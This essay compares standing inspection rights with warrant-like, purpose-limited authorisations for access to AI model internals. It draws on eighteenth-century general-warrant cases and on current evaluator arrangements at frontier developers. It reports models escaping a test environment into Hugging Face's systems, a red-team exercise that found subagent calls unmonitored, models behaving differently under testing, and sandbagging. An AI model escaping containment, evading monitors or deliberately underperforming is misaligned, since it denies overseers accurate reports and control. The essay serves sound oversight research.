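# Particularity Requirements for Access to AI Model Internals: Standing Inspection Rights or Purpose-Limited Authorisations

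## What is inspected in an AI model, by whom and on what terms

Particularity requirements for access to AI model internals require anyone who wants to look inside an AI model to state first what they are looking for, which records they need and when the inspection will end. "Model internals" means whatever lies behind a model's outputs, chiefly the numbers used to produce them. "Particularity" comes from search law, which requires a warrant to describe the place officers may search and the things they seek. This rule goes back to the ban on general warrants, which let officers search without naming either. The alternative to particularity requirements is a standing right to inspect, which lets the inspector examine whatever seems worth examining.

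For years the choice between standing inspection rights and purpose-limited authorisations hardly arose, because developers let outsiders do little more than send questions to a model. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both committed to letting independent assessors work inside their companies, so the terms of that access now matter a good deal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history.

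### What one question leaves behind

Suppose a man with high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen with his tablets, and the chatbot replies that he can, no problem. For many patients that is bad advice, since ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the drugs that lower it. An inspector wants to know how the model came to give it. (The case and its numbers are invented; the kinds of record are real.)

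The reply shows little more than that the answer was wrong. An inspector can learn more from the word probabilities used to produce it. A language model scores every candidate for the next word and picks one of the most likely. If "yes" scored 52 percent and "no" 45, the model came close to giving the opposite answer, and an inspector who asked the question ten more times would expect to see both answers.

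Many models also produce a chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before or between their answers and actions. Here the model might write that the user sounds anxious, so it should keep the reply short and skip the interactions. An inspector would learn far more from that line than from the reply, provided it reflects what actually drove the answer, which isn't guaranteed. Developers often keep the raw text from the public, so evaluators have to negotiate access to it.

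Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a particular input. The man's words become long lists of numbers, which each of the model's many layers transforms and passes to the next. Nobody can read these numbers by eye, so an inspector uses a probe, a small program trained to detect some property from a model's activations or outputs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to detect lies in the responses of four large language models. Each probe took a query and the model's response and classified the response as honest or a lie. They first gave the probes only the response text, then added the word probabilities, and then added the hidden layers one at a time, starting from the output end. On the ibuprofen question, a good probe might help to distinguish a model that was mistaken from one whose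 activations contained the right answer while its reply gave the wrong one.

The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model turns input into output. The most capable models, called frontier models, have hundreds of billions or trillions of them, according to *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors. The weights are the same for this man as for every other user, and on their own they hold no trace of his conversation. But an inspector who has them can run the model, put his question to it in a thousand variants and record the activations each time, or train the model a little further and see what behaviour emerges. The weights therefore let an inspector compute the activations for any input, whereas a recorded set of activations covers only one.

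Two more records, the training data and the usage logs, sit outside the model. The training data might show where the advice came from, such as old forum posts about painkillers or example conversations in which human raters preferred the comforting answer. The usage logs are the developer's record of what people asked and what the model did. They would hold the man's question, his account and perhaps the earlier messages in which he described his condition. Only the logs show how many people got this advice. When a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer, the logs also list its actions.

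### Black, grey and white boxes

People who write about audits classify access by how much of the model an auditor can reach. The usual terms come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the definitions that most later work on AI follows. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as word probabilities or a portion of the activations. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the whole model, including its weights, all activations and gradients (numbers that show how a small change in one part of the model would alter its output), and can fine-tune it (train it further).

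Casper and colleagues added outside-the-box access to these categories. It covers source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the findings of the developer's own tests. Usage logs also fit here. An auditor can have extensive outside-the-box access without white-box access, or the reverse. Casper and colleagues also described a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which the auditor may run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights.

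The boundaries between these types of access are less firm than their names suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code and the training procedure in white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues classify them as outside-the-box access. Fine-tuning on an auditor's own data counts as white-box in one scheme and grey-box in another. A contract that grants "white-box access" without further detail therefore leaves room for dispute, which a list of the specific records covered would reduce.

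*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the most detailed scale so far. It defines three access levels, each including everything in the level before, based on the depth of access, the information that comes with the model and the time allowed. Earlier schemes mostly left out information and time.

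| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time | Suggested for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries, chains of thought, versions from different points in training, versions without harmlessness training, safety filters on or off | Minimal: the developer's standing instructions to the model, topics in and out of the training data, safeguards in place | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
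| AL2 | Grey-box: word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, responses of the safety filters | Substantial: tool and data settings, methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: all activations and gradients, fine-tuning toward an objective the evaluator defines, the safety filters themselves | Comprehensive: breakdown of datasets, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that hang on the result |

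The scale is useful because the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls on its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum that would satisfy the code. The access given had often fallen short of even that. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week, and as of January no outside evaluator had piloted white-box methods on a closed model. Developers have reasons to limit access, since each deeper level reveals more information. An evaluator can sometimes work out a model's size and architecture from word probabilities alone.

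*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar-looking scale, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for a different purpose. Its levels indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, and at the top level the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company.

AL1 to AL3 measure the depth of access but do not determine its scope. An evaluator might have AL3 access to answer one question about one model, or any question that comes up.

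### Who does the inspecting

Government bodies inspect AI models with two aims. One is to check whether a company has followed the rules, which lawyers call an administrative inspection to distinguish it from a search for evidence of a crime. The state hands some of this work to others. Illinois' SB 315, for example, obliges large frontier developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance each year. The state also relies on companies' own reports. California's SB 53 requires them to report "critical safety incidents", but it defines the term so narrowly that, as Goyal and colleagues point out, the Hugging Face breach did not trigger the duty.

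The other aim of inspection is to learn what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) do this work. Both deal with OpenAI under voluntary agreements rather than legal compulsion, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the two bodies several versions of their safety filters and details of known vulnerabilities so that they could look for others.

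Outside evaluators are mostly nonprofits and research firms. Developers tend to describe the evaluators' job modestly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes it as confirming claims about safety or adding evidence to them. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to have a much wider scope, examining the whole company as well as its models and covering deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction.

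METR, one of the best-known evaluators, spent February and March 2026 assessing whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* records that each company supplied its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. In March, METR also sent a staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to attack the systems that monitor its internal agents. The staff member was the first embedded evaluator at a frontier developer, meaning an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its internal systems. Among other things, the exercise found a bug that left unmonitored the calls of "subagents", which are helpers that an agent starts for itself.

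A developer's own monitors also inspect its models, and they see more than any other inspector. They are largely software. Classifiers screen traffic for misuse, other programs scan chains of thought for signs of deception, and people review some of what the software flags. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that internal teams may have full white-box access, while external researchers often have only black-box access. Nobody at the company needs new permission each time a monitor reads a transcript. Monitors also miss things, and Charnock and colleagues, in their September paper on embedded assessments, propose that outside evaluators check what share of agent activity the monitors cover, how reliably they catch harm and whether anyone acts on the flags.

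### Two permissions

The difference between the two kinds of permission is easiest to see on paper. Here is an invented one of the open-ended kind:

> The Evaluator may examine any model, record or log that the Developer holds, by any method, for as long as this agreement lasts. The Evaluator need not give reasons.

And a limited one, for the ibuprofen problem:

> From 1 to 26 March 2027 the Evaluator may test whether Model X gives false medical reassurance. It may run 3,000 prompts of its own through Model X and apply a lie-detection probe to the activations. It may not read users' conversations. Any further inspection needs a new permission.

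The first permission grants standing access, a continuing right to examine material on request without fresh approval for each inquiry. The second is a scoped authorisation, which permits one inspection and states its purpose, material, methods and end date. Suppose the evaluator, while running those prompts, notices signs that Model X behaves differently when it is being tested. This is an incidental finding, something important that an inspector comes across without authority to look for it. The evaluator can follow it up under standing access, but under the scoped authorisation must stop and request permission, which may be refused.

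Either document could also include a clause allowing the Evaluator to use what it learns only to assess safety, and forbidding it to pass on any user's identity. Such a clause is a use limit, which restricts what an inspector may do with information after seeing it but does not restrict the search itself.

Real agreements mix these elements. The arrangement described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) comes closest to standing access. It gives six METR staff "employee-like access", with company laptops and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after that announcement, was subject to broader terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public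 information. The evaluators could share their broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative, on the ground that it could help rival developers.

OpenAI has kept closer to scoped access. For the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, three researchers from the research groups METR and Redwood Research had six days on site and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors. One of them, Transluce, has six weeks with a handful of models, raw chains of thought and a selection of the company's alignment tests, which check for faults such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Another assessor,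 Apollo Research, has six people on site for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but they too work under "scoped rules of access" and in four named areas. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access. The pilot looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

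Three positions underlie these contracts. The first, authorisation by purpose, would require a separate authorisation, limited in scope, for each inspection, much as a search needs a warrant. Supporters of the second, standing access, hold that inspectors should examine whatever they choose because they cannot know beforehand where the trouble lies. The third is a compromise that would give inspectors broad access but limit how they use what they see.

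Supporters of standing inspection rights and supporters of purpose-limited authorisations disagree about whether the US Constitution requires a government inspector to state a scope at all. They also disagree on a technical question, because the same weights produce every answer a model gives and it is unclear whether anyone can search them for one thing only. Other disputes concern how much a narrow inspection misses and whether the company, the inspector or a third party should set its limits. The two sides also differ over whose information an open-ended search exposes, since the logs that contain a developer's secrets also contain users' private questions, such as those about their medication.

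## How general warrants came to be banned

The nearest eighteenth-century equivalent of standing access was the writ of assistance, which British customs officers used to look for smuggled goods. Anyone holding a writ could enter any house by day, with a constable, and search it without asking a court first. The *Editorial Note* in the Legal Papers of John Adams describes these writs as "general standing warrants". They stayed valid until six months after the death of the reigning monarch.

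Parliament may never have meant to grant such broad search powers. Under an Act of 1660, an officer could get a warrant to search a house for specific goods after someone had sworn that the goods had been imported illegally. An Act of 1662 allowed searches by "writ of assistance" without mentioning an oath, and the Exchequer, the court that dealt with revenue, came to issue writs without limits. In practice, however, senior customs officers in England usually wanted the same evidence that a justice of the peace would have required for an ordinary search warrant, and an officer who searched and found nothing was liable for damages. In 1696 Parliament gave customs officers in the colonies the same powers as those in England.

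### James Otis and the Boston writs

When George II died in October 1760, the Massachusetts writs were about to lapse. Charles Paxton and other customs officers needed new ones, and a group of Boston merchants opposed them in Paxton's Case. The colony's Superior Court heard the argument in February 1761, while John Adams, then a young lawyer, took notes.

According to Adams's *Abstract of the Argument*, Jeremiah Gridley, arguing for the Crown, admitted that the writ took away "the common privileges of Englishmen". He argued that necessity justified it because customs revenue paid for the fleet and the army. He also pointed out that the colony already let tax collectors seize a debtor's goods and jail him before any court had ruled on the debt.

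James Otis, arguing for the merchants, accepted that officers could search houses for contraband under "special" writs, for which the officer swore that he suspected certain goods were in a certain house. He objected to a writ that any subject of the king could use, that never expired in practice, and that let the holder and his servants enter wherever they liked on bare suspicion. The holder also made no "return", or report to the court on what he had done.

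Otis gave the example of a customs officer named Ware, who had taken over his writ from a colleague. Ware was brought before a Justice Wally for swearing or breaking the Sabbath. Afterwards, Ware offered to show the justice "a little of my power" and searched the justice's house from the garret to the cellar, and then the constable's house.

Otis lost. The chief justice asked how the Exchequer handled such writs and learned that it granted them freely. After a second hearing in November, the judges unanimously upheld the Boston writs. Adams wrote nearly sixty years later that American independence was born in that courtroom. But the editors of his legal papers think officers' renewed attempts to get writs after 1767 did more to spread resistance, though they grant that Otis's ideas helped keep it going.

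Some of the speech's wording is also doubtful. It appeared in print in 1773, and Adams complained that the man who took his notes to the newspaper had added "two or three bombastic expressions". The closing call to demolish a "monster of oppression" may be one of these additions, since it also appears in a barrister's speech in London in 1765. The legal argument is more reliable because it matches the rough notes Adams made in court.

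### The English cases

Britain's secretaries of state used their own kind of general warrant to find the people behind hostile newspapers and pamphlets. They had issued hundreds since the Restoration of 1660, according to vLex's *Wilkes Cases*. Few of the victims had the money or the nerve to sue.

In 1763 Lord Halifax, a secretary of state, ordered four messengers to arrest the printers and publishers of issue 45 of the *North Briton*, a paper that attacked the government. He named nobody, so the messengers decided whom to arrest. They arrested a printer's journeyman called Huckle, held him for about six hours and treated him well. In *Huckle v. Money*, Chief Justice Charles Pratt said that £20 might have been enough for the personal injury. He let the jury's far larger award stand because the jurors had watched the government defend what he regarded as arbitrary power.

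John Wilkes, the paper's main author and a member of Parliament, brought the most famous of these suits. Messengers had entered his house and taken his books and papers, and he sued Wood, an official who was there during the search. According to the report of *Wilkes v. Wood* in The Founders' Constitution, a collection of historical documents, Pratt objected in his directions to the jury that the warrant named no offender, that nobody had made an inventory of what the messengers took, and that they could search "wherever their suspicions may chance to fall". He said that such a power, if a minister really had it, would threaten every person in the kingdom. The jury deliberated for about half an hour and awarded Wilkes £1,000.

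According to the London Review of Books' *Entick v. Carrington*, the search behind *Entick v Carrington* happened earlier, in November 1762, but John Entick sued only once the *North Briton* cases had started to succeed. The warrant against him was much more specific than the one against Wilkes's paper. Halifax named Entick, listed seven issues of *The Monitor*, the weekly he was supposed to have written, and relied on a signed statement from a bookseller. But he also told the messengers to bring in Entick's "books and papers" without saying which. They spent four hours in the house, read what they chose and took some of it away.

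In BAILII's report of *Entick v Carrington*, the Court of Common Pleas, under the same Charles Pratt (by then Lord Camden), found the warrant "wholly illegal and void". Entick got £300. The judges compared his case with a search for stolen goods, which required an oath that a theft had taken place and strong reason to think the goods were in the house to be searched. In Entick's case, the messengers could take bank bills undetected because there was no witness or inventory.

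*Entick* is weaker support for a rule of particularity than its fame suggests, because much of the judgment depends on who issued the warrant. The judges found no statute or old authority that let a secretary of state order such a search. When the government argued that it was better to seize a libel before publication, the judges replied that Parliament could make that lawful if it agreed. A vague warrant authorised by an Act of Parliament would have been a harder case.

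Lord Mansfield faced the same problem in the Court of King's Bench in *Leach v Money* (1765). Leach was Huckle's employer. The messengers had arrested him under the *North Briton* warrant because of a private tip that he was the printer. They hadn't seized his papers under it, so the judges discussed only the arrest. In The Founders' Constitution's *Money v. Leach*, Mansfield says that an officer should not decide whom the evidence points to: "The magistrate ought to judge; and should give certain directions to the officer." All four judges thought the warrant bad, but they had heard only a first round of argument. Mansfield also distinguished writs of assistance, because Parliament had authorised them. The English cases therefore gave Boston's merchants arguments against general warrants but no legal protection from the writs of assistance they faced.

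### Eight state clauses

Americans who wanted the ban on general warrants to bind legislatures as well as ministers had to write it into their constitutions. Eight states did so before the federal Bill of Rights.

Virginia acted first, on 12 June 1776. The *Virginia Declaration of Rights* condemns general warrants that allow officers to search "without evidence of a fact committed", or to seize people the warrant does not name or whose offence it does not describe. It requires evidence but not an oath, and it does not declare a general right to be left alone. The *North Carolina Declaration of Rights* follows it closely.

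The *Pennsylvania Declaration of Rights* instead starts with the people's right to hold themselves, their houses, papers and possessions "free from search and seizure". It treats warrants without a sworn foundation or a particular description as violations of that right, but does not use the phrase "general warrant". Vermont's *1777 Constitution* copies the article almost word for word.

The *Delaware Declaration of Rights* and Maryland's *Proceedings of Convention* call a warrant without an oath "grievous and oppressive", and a general warrant, one that fails to name or describe the place or the person, "illegal". Neither state required a description of the things officers might take, so a warrant for one man and all his papers, like the one in *Entick*, would have satisfied the rule on general warrants.

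The *Massachusetts Constitution of 1780* introduced the word "unreasonable". It gives every subject a right to be secure from "all unreasonable searches, and seizures" and calls for an oath and a "special designation" of the persons or objects concerned. John Adams drafted the Massachusetts declaration, and Clancy's *The Framers' Intent* sets Adams's work against the background of the Boston writs and the English cases. The *New Hampshire Bill of Rights* of 1784 is a near copy of the Massachusetts provision.

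| State | Condemns general warrants by name | Declares a right | Requires | Verdict on bad warrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 1776 | Yes | No | Evidence | "grievous and oppressive" |
| Pennsylvania, 1776 | No | Yes | Oath or affirmation | "contrary to that right" |
| Delaware, 1776 | Yes | No | Oath | "illegal" if general |
| Maryland, 1776 | Yes | No | Oath or affirmation | "illegal" if general |
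| North Carolina, 1776 | Yes | No | Evidence | "dangerous to liberty" |
| Vermont, 1777 | No | Yes | Oath or affirmation | "contrary to that right" |
| Massachusetts, 1780 | No | Yes, against "unreasonable" searches | Oath or affirmation | "contrary to this right" |
| New Hampshire, 1784 | No | Yes, against "unreasonable" searches | Oath or affirmation | "contrary to this right" |

All eight declarations describe what "ought not" to happen, and none uses "shall not". Delaware and Maryland come closest to a plain prohibition by calling general warrants illegal. The softer verb may not have mattered much at the time, since Pennsylvania and North Carolina both made their declarations part of their constitutions, which nobody was to violate "on any pretence". North Carolina later changed the wording of its clause on *General warrants* to "shall not be granted". Massachusetts and New Hampshire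 left their legislatures more room than the others by allowing warrants in the cases, and with the formalities, that the laws prescribed.

New Hampshire later revised its clause, *Searches and Seizures Regulated*, which now mentions "prosecutions for criminal matters". Those words may limit only the rule for arrest warrants, or they may also limit the rule for search warrants. If they limit both, the rule for search warrants would not cover a warrant for a regulatory inspection.

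### The words of the Fourth Amendment

The federal version, ratified in 1791, combines Pennsylvania's approach with Virginia's: it declares a right and then sets conditions for warrants.

The Fourth Amendment begins with "the right of the people to be secure", which treats the right as something people already had. The right covers "their persons, houses, papers, and effects". The amendment lists papers separately, as Pennsylvania had, and effects are movable belongings. A developer who wanted this wording to protect model weights or usage logs would have to argue that they are papers or effects.

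The Fourth Amendment protects people against "unreasonable searches and seizures". It does not define "unreasonable", and most of the later argument comes from that word. It also does not state when officers need a warrant and when they may act on their own judgment. *Recovering the Original Fourth Amendment* (Davies, 1999) identifies this omission as the source of the modern dispute.

The second half is about warrants and finally uses the verb "shall". No warrant may be issued without "probable cause", roughly a good reason to expect that the search will find something. It is less clear how closely a judge must examine that reason. Arcila (2007) points out that the phrase could support several requirements, which would give judges very different roles. The oath requirement makes a particular person answerable for the facts.

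The Fourth Amendment's particularity clause requires a warrant "particularly describing the place to be searched, and the persons or things to be ...". By including things, it closes the gap that Delaware and Maryland had left. The singular "place" may also be deliberate. James Madison's draft had "places", and according to Law & Liberty's *The Original Meaning of the Fourth Amendment*, the historian William Cuddihy believes the sources support reading the change as a ban on warrants for several places at once. On that reading, it would matter whether a copy of a model on a thousand servers is one place or a thousand.

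The clause does not require a warrant to state a purpose, a method or an end date. It also does not require an inventory or a return, although Pratt had complained about the lack of an inventory and Otis about the lack of a return. Requiring a scoped authorisation for an AI inspection therefore goes further than the constitutional text. Virginia's clause came closer to requiring a purpose, because a warrant to seize a person had to describe the offence.

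In Madison's draft of the Fourth Amendment, which Law & Liberty's *The Legislative History of the Fourth Amendment* reproduces, the right against unreasonable searches and seizures was not to be violated "by warrants issued without probable cause" or without a particular description. The draft mentioned no other violation. During the House debate of August 1789, either Egbert Benson or Elbridge Gerry (the records disagree) moved to replace "by warrants issuing" with "and no warrant shall issue", according to the Quill Project, an archive of constitutional debates. The final text has that wording, which separates the right against unreasonable searches and seizures from the requirements for warrants.

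### What a particular description achieves

Otis, Pratt and Mansfield worried most about the officer's discretion, and particularity limits it. If the warrant names the house and the goods, someone else has already decided where to look, and the officer can't use it to search the home of a justice who has annoyed him.

Particularity also ties the search to evidence. An applicant who must name the house and the goods has to know something about them first, as in the stolen-goods searches that the *Entick* judges described. An applicant for a general warrant could obtain one on a hunch or with no grounds at all.

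A householder can tell whether officers are exceeding their orders only from the description in the warrant. An Act passed to protect constables, which the messengers tried to use in *Entick*, already required anyone suing a constable over a search to demand to see the warrant and receive a copy first. But a copy is of little use to a householder if the warrant authorises everything.

A warrant's description also matters after the search, when a court compares what the officers did with what the warrant allowed. In *Wilkes*, the court had no list of the missing papers, and the officials who could have supplied one did not do so.

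An agreement on access to AI models can provide some of these protections without the others. Anthropic's limit of six METR staff would meet Otis's complaint about servants and strangers, but those six could still decide what to look at. A developer's automatic log of every file an evaluator opens would be a better record than any Pratt could have asked for, but it wouldn't limit in advance which files the evaluator may open. A permission that names one model but covers every document about it has the same fault as Entick's warrant. These analogies are imperfect, because a messenger broke locks on a minister's orders, whereas an evaluator comes in under a contract that the company has signed.

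### What the founders meant to forbid

Historians and lawyers still argue about how much the amendment was meant to prohibit. Morgan Cloud, a law professor at Emory, warned in *Searching through History; Searching for History* (1996) that lawyers' histories of the amendment had been one-sided, partly because they were incomplete.

Thomas Davies takes the narrowest view of the founders' aim. He reads the historical complaints as "almost exclusively about the need to ban house searches under general warrants". He argues that the founders said little about searches without a warrant because officers then had little authority to make them, and that they used "unreasonable" to condemn general warrants rather than to set a test for judges to apply. Madison's draft fits this account well. So do the cases, since every search that Otis and Pratt attacked took place under a writ or a warrant.

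Akhil Amar thinks the first half of the amendment matters more than the second. In his 1994 article, which Georgetown Law's *Related Citations* summarises, he found no founding-era evidence of a general duty to get a warrant. A search had only to be reasonable, and someone who thought it unreasonable could sue for trespass, as Huckle, Wilkes and Entick all did. On this view, warrants were dangerous because they shielded officers from such suits, so the founders made them hard to get. A Heritage Foundation essay reaches much the same conclusion from the English cases. Amar's account explains the second half of the amendment well, but it fits less well with Madison's draft, where "unreasonable" described only searches under defective warrants.

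Laura Donohue, a law professor at Georgetown, reads the amendment more broadly than either. She argues that "unreasonable" meant contrary to the reason of the common law, which barred officers from entering a house without a specific warrant except in narrow cases such as the pursuit of a felon. Law & Liberty's *The Original Fourth Amendment and Unreasonable Searches and Seizures* notes that, in her view, the founders adopted the strand of English thought most protective of liberty. Pennsylvania's unqualified right to be free from search supports her reading. But Congress did not write a warrant requirement into the text, though it could have done so in a few words.

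Of the three, Davies has the best evidence about what angered people in the 1760s and 1770s. But that evidence doesn't settle what the adopted text requires, and the change from Madison's single clause to two gives Amar and Donohue some support.

This history suggests that the founders' concerns extended beyond criminal investigations. Customs officers enforced trade regulations, and a search for untaxed molasses resembled a modern inspection more than a murder inquiry. Davies emphasised revenue searches of homes in a 2010 article that Georgetown Law also lists. The founding-era complaints contain much less about business premises, which makes them a less direct guide to searches of offices or data centres.

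The three readings have different consequences for a government inspector who wants to examine an AI model. Taken literally, Davies's history would place few limits on an inspection without a warrant, but any warrant the inspector did obtain would have to be particular. That would give officials more freedom than the founders expected, because modern inspectors hold powers that a constable in 1791 did not. Under Amar's reading, a standing right to inspect could be lawful if it was reasonable in the circumstances. A stated scope would help show that it was reasonable but would not be essential, and the developer's remedy would be to sue afterwards. Donohue's reading would restrict standing access the most if courts extended it from houses to company premises, because an inspector would then need either a specific warrant or the company's consent.

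## The case for authorising each inspection by purpose

Ware, the customs officer in Otis's story, searched a justice's house because the justice had called him to account, and Ware's writ allowed the search. Supporters of purpose-limited authorisations fear that a standing right to inspect AI models would invite the same abuse. An official who disliked a company, or wanted a concession from it in another dispute, could announce an inspection of everything and hint that it might be shorter if the company cooperated. The company would struggle to show that the inspection was a pretext, because the official never had to give a reason for it.

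A hostile official can still invent a reason, but others can test it. If the stated worry is that a model helps people make nerve agents and the inspector spends the week reading board minutes, the company can cite the mismatch as evidence in court.

Access granted for safety can also be used for other purposes. Suppose the inspector in the ibuprofen case copies 200,000 conversations about medicines to count how many people got the bad advice. A year later, another department asks for the ones that mention buying prescription drugs abroad. The same can happen with models, since an agency that obtains a model to test its hacking skills then has a tool for hacking. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI, told the European Commission that anyone with a model's weights can retrain and repurpose it. A use limit could forbid such reuse. A scoped authorisation goes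 further by keeping the inspector from copying the conversations at all, so there are none to pass on.

The third argument is that authorising each inspection by purpose makes the findings more reliable. An evaluator who runs fifty unrelated tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, has a 92 percent chance of at least one false alarm. If the evaluator publishes only that result, readers cannot tell it from a real discovery. When the question and the test are fixed beforehand, anyone can compare the plan with the report. This protects the public as well as the company, because an evaluator friendly to the company cannot quietly drop a question that produced an awkward answer.

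All three arguments rest on reasoning and on past experience with searches, because inspections of frontier models are too recent to have a track record of abuse.

### The Fable 5 order

The critics' best recent example concerns the release of a model rather than an inspection. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own staff, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

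Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government did not publish the legal basis for the order, which was probably export control law. The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, described a grave "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Outsiders had no written findings to consult, so they could not judge which account was right.

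Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argues that such loosely defined powers let an administration retaliate against companies it dislikes, and that restrictions should come with public reasons and a chance to appeal. There were grounds to suspect retaliation, since Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. But this doesn't prove a pretext, and the warning about the jailbreak reportedly came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors. The order gave nobody a right to look inside the models, but it is relevant to inspection because a recorded reason would have given critics and defenders something definite to argue about.

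### From warrant to authorisation

No published proposal seems to apply all the requirements of a search warrant to inspections of model internals. The argument below is therefore an analogy, with some practical details from existing work on evaluator access.

A warrant names the place to be searched. An authorisation to inspect a model would similarly name the system, the version and the kinds of record. The model's name is not enough, because a developer may hold a dozen builds from different points in training, and each may behave differently with its safety filters on or off. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, Uuk (2026) recommends that evaluators see a model both before and after the developer adds safeguards. An authorisation could name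 both versions. Permission to read one kind of record would not extend to others, so an inspector authorised to read activations could not also read users' conversations.

The requirement to describe the things sought is harder to apply to AI models. An inspector looking for a hidden capability has no object to describe, as a customs officer looking for smuggled brandy did. The inspector can still describe the evidence that would show whether the model has the capability, such as a particular gap between two test scores.

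The inspector has to state a reason for the inspection, which is a lower standard than probable cause. A strict probable-cause rule would forbid many useful audits, because they begin without any suspicion. The reason might be a complaint, a strange test result or a large jump in capability, but it has to explain why the inspector is asking this question about this model.

A signed statement replaces the oath and makes one person answerable for the facts in the application. An independent approver, who works for neither the inspector nor the company, takes the magistrate's role. Finding such a person is a separate problem, but Mansfield's objection in *Leach* applies to any scheme that lets the inspector decide how far the inspection goes.

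The inventory becomes a log of queries and findings, which software can keep automatically. Charnock and colleagues list such audit trails among the safeguards AI companies could borrow from other industries. They also suggest temporary accounts that disable themselves, and "least privilege" access, which gives evaluators only the information their role requires.

Accounts that expire automatically would enforce an authorisation's end date. The authorisation also needs a rule for emergencies, when waiting for approval would be dangerous, and a rule for incidental findings. Without the second rule, an inspector who came across something alarming would have to ignore it or break the agreement.

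### An authorisation for one audit

An evaluator might ask whether a model is "sandbagging", or deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. Testing from the outside may miss this. Uuk cites METR's warning that the set-up for its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model".

The authorisation below is an illustration. The model, the dates and all the figures are invented.

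> **Authorisation to inspect Larch 3, granted 5 April 2027**
>
> 1. *Question.* Is Larch 3 much better at finding security flaws in code than its test scores suggest?
> 2. *Reason.* In the developer's tests, the build of 9 February found 61 of 100 planted flaws. The release build of 22 March found 38, although it did better on every other programming test.
> 3. *Systems.* The evaluator may use only these two builds. It may run the release build with safety filters on or off, and the February build with them off.
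> 4. *Records.* The evaluator may read the outputs, chains of thought and activations that its own queries produce, and the developer's reports on its security tests. It may not read users' conversations.
> 5. *Methods.* The evaluator may send up to 12,000 queries, apply probes to the activations, and train a copy of each build on the same 200 worked examples. All copies stay on the developer's servers.
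> 6. *Test.* The evaluator will report a hidden capability if the extra training raises the release build's average score by at least 15 flaws more than it raises the February build's.
> 7. *Dates.* Access runs from 12 April to 14 May 2027. The evaluator's accounts close automatically at 6 p.m. on the last day.
> 8. *Log.* The system records every query, training run and file opened. The approver holds the log, and the developer may read it from 17 May.
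> 9. *Retention.* The evaluator deletes the retrained copies by 21 May 2027, and all outputs and activations by 13 August 2027. The approver deletes the log on 14 May 2029.
> 10. *Emergencies.* If waiting would risk serious harm, the evaluator may exceed clauses 3 to 5 for up to 48 hours, but only as far as the danger requires. It must tell the approver within 12 hours.
> 11. *Incidental findings.* The evaluator may record and report anything important it comes across, but may not investigate further. The developer must preserve the related records. The approver must decide on any request for an extension within three working days.
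> 12. *Statement.* "I believe the facts in clause 2 are true. I have no financial interest in the developer or its competitors." The lead evaluator signs this statement and the approver countersigns it.

The query limit is based on the design of the test. The evaluator needs scores for five set-ups: the release build with filters, without filters and after extra training, and the February build before and after extra training. Making 20 attempts at each of 100 tasks in all five set-ups takes 10,000 queries, which leaves 2,000 for mistakes and repeats.

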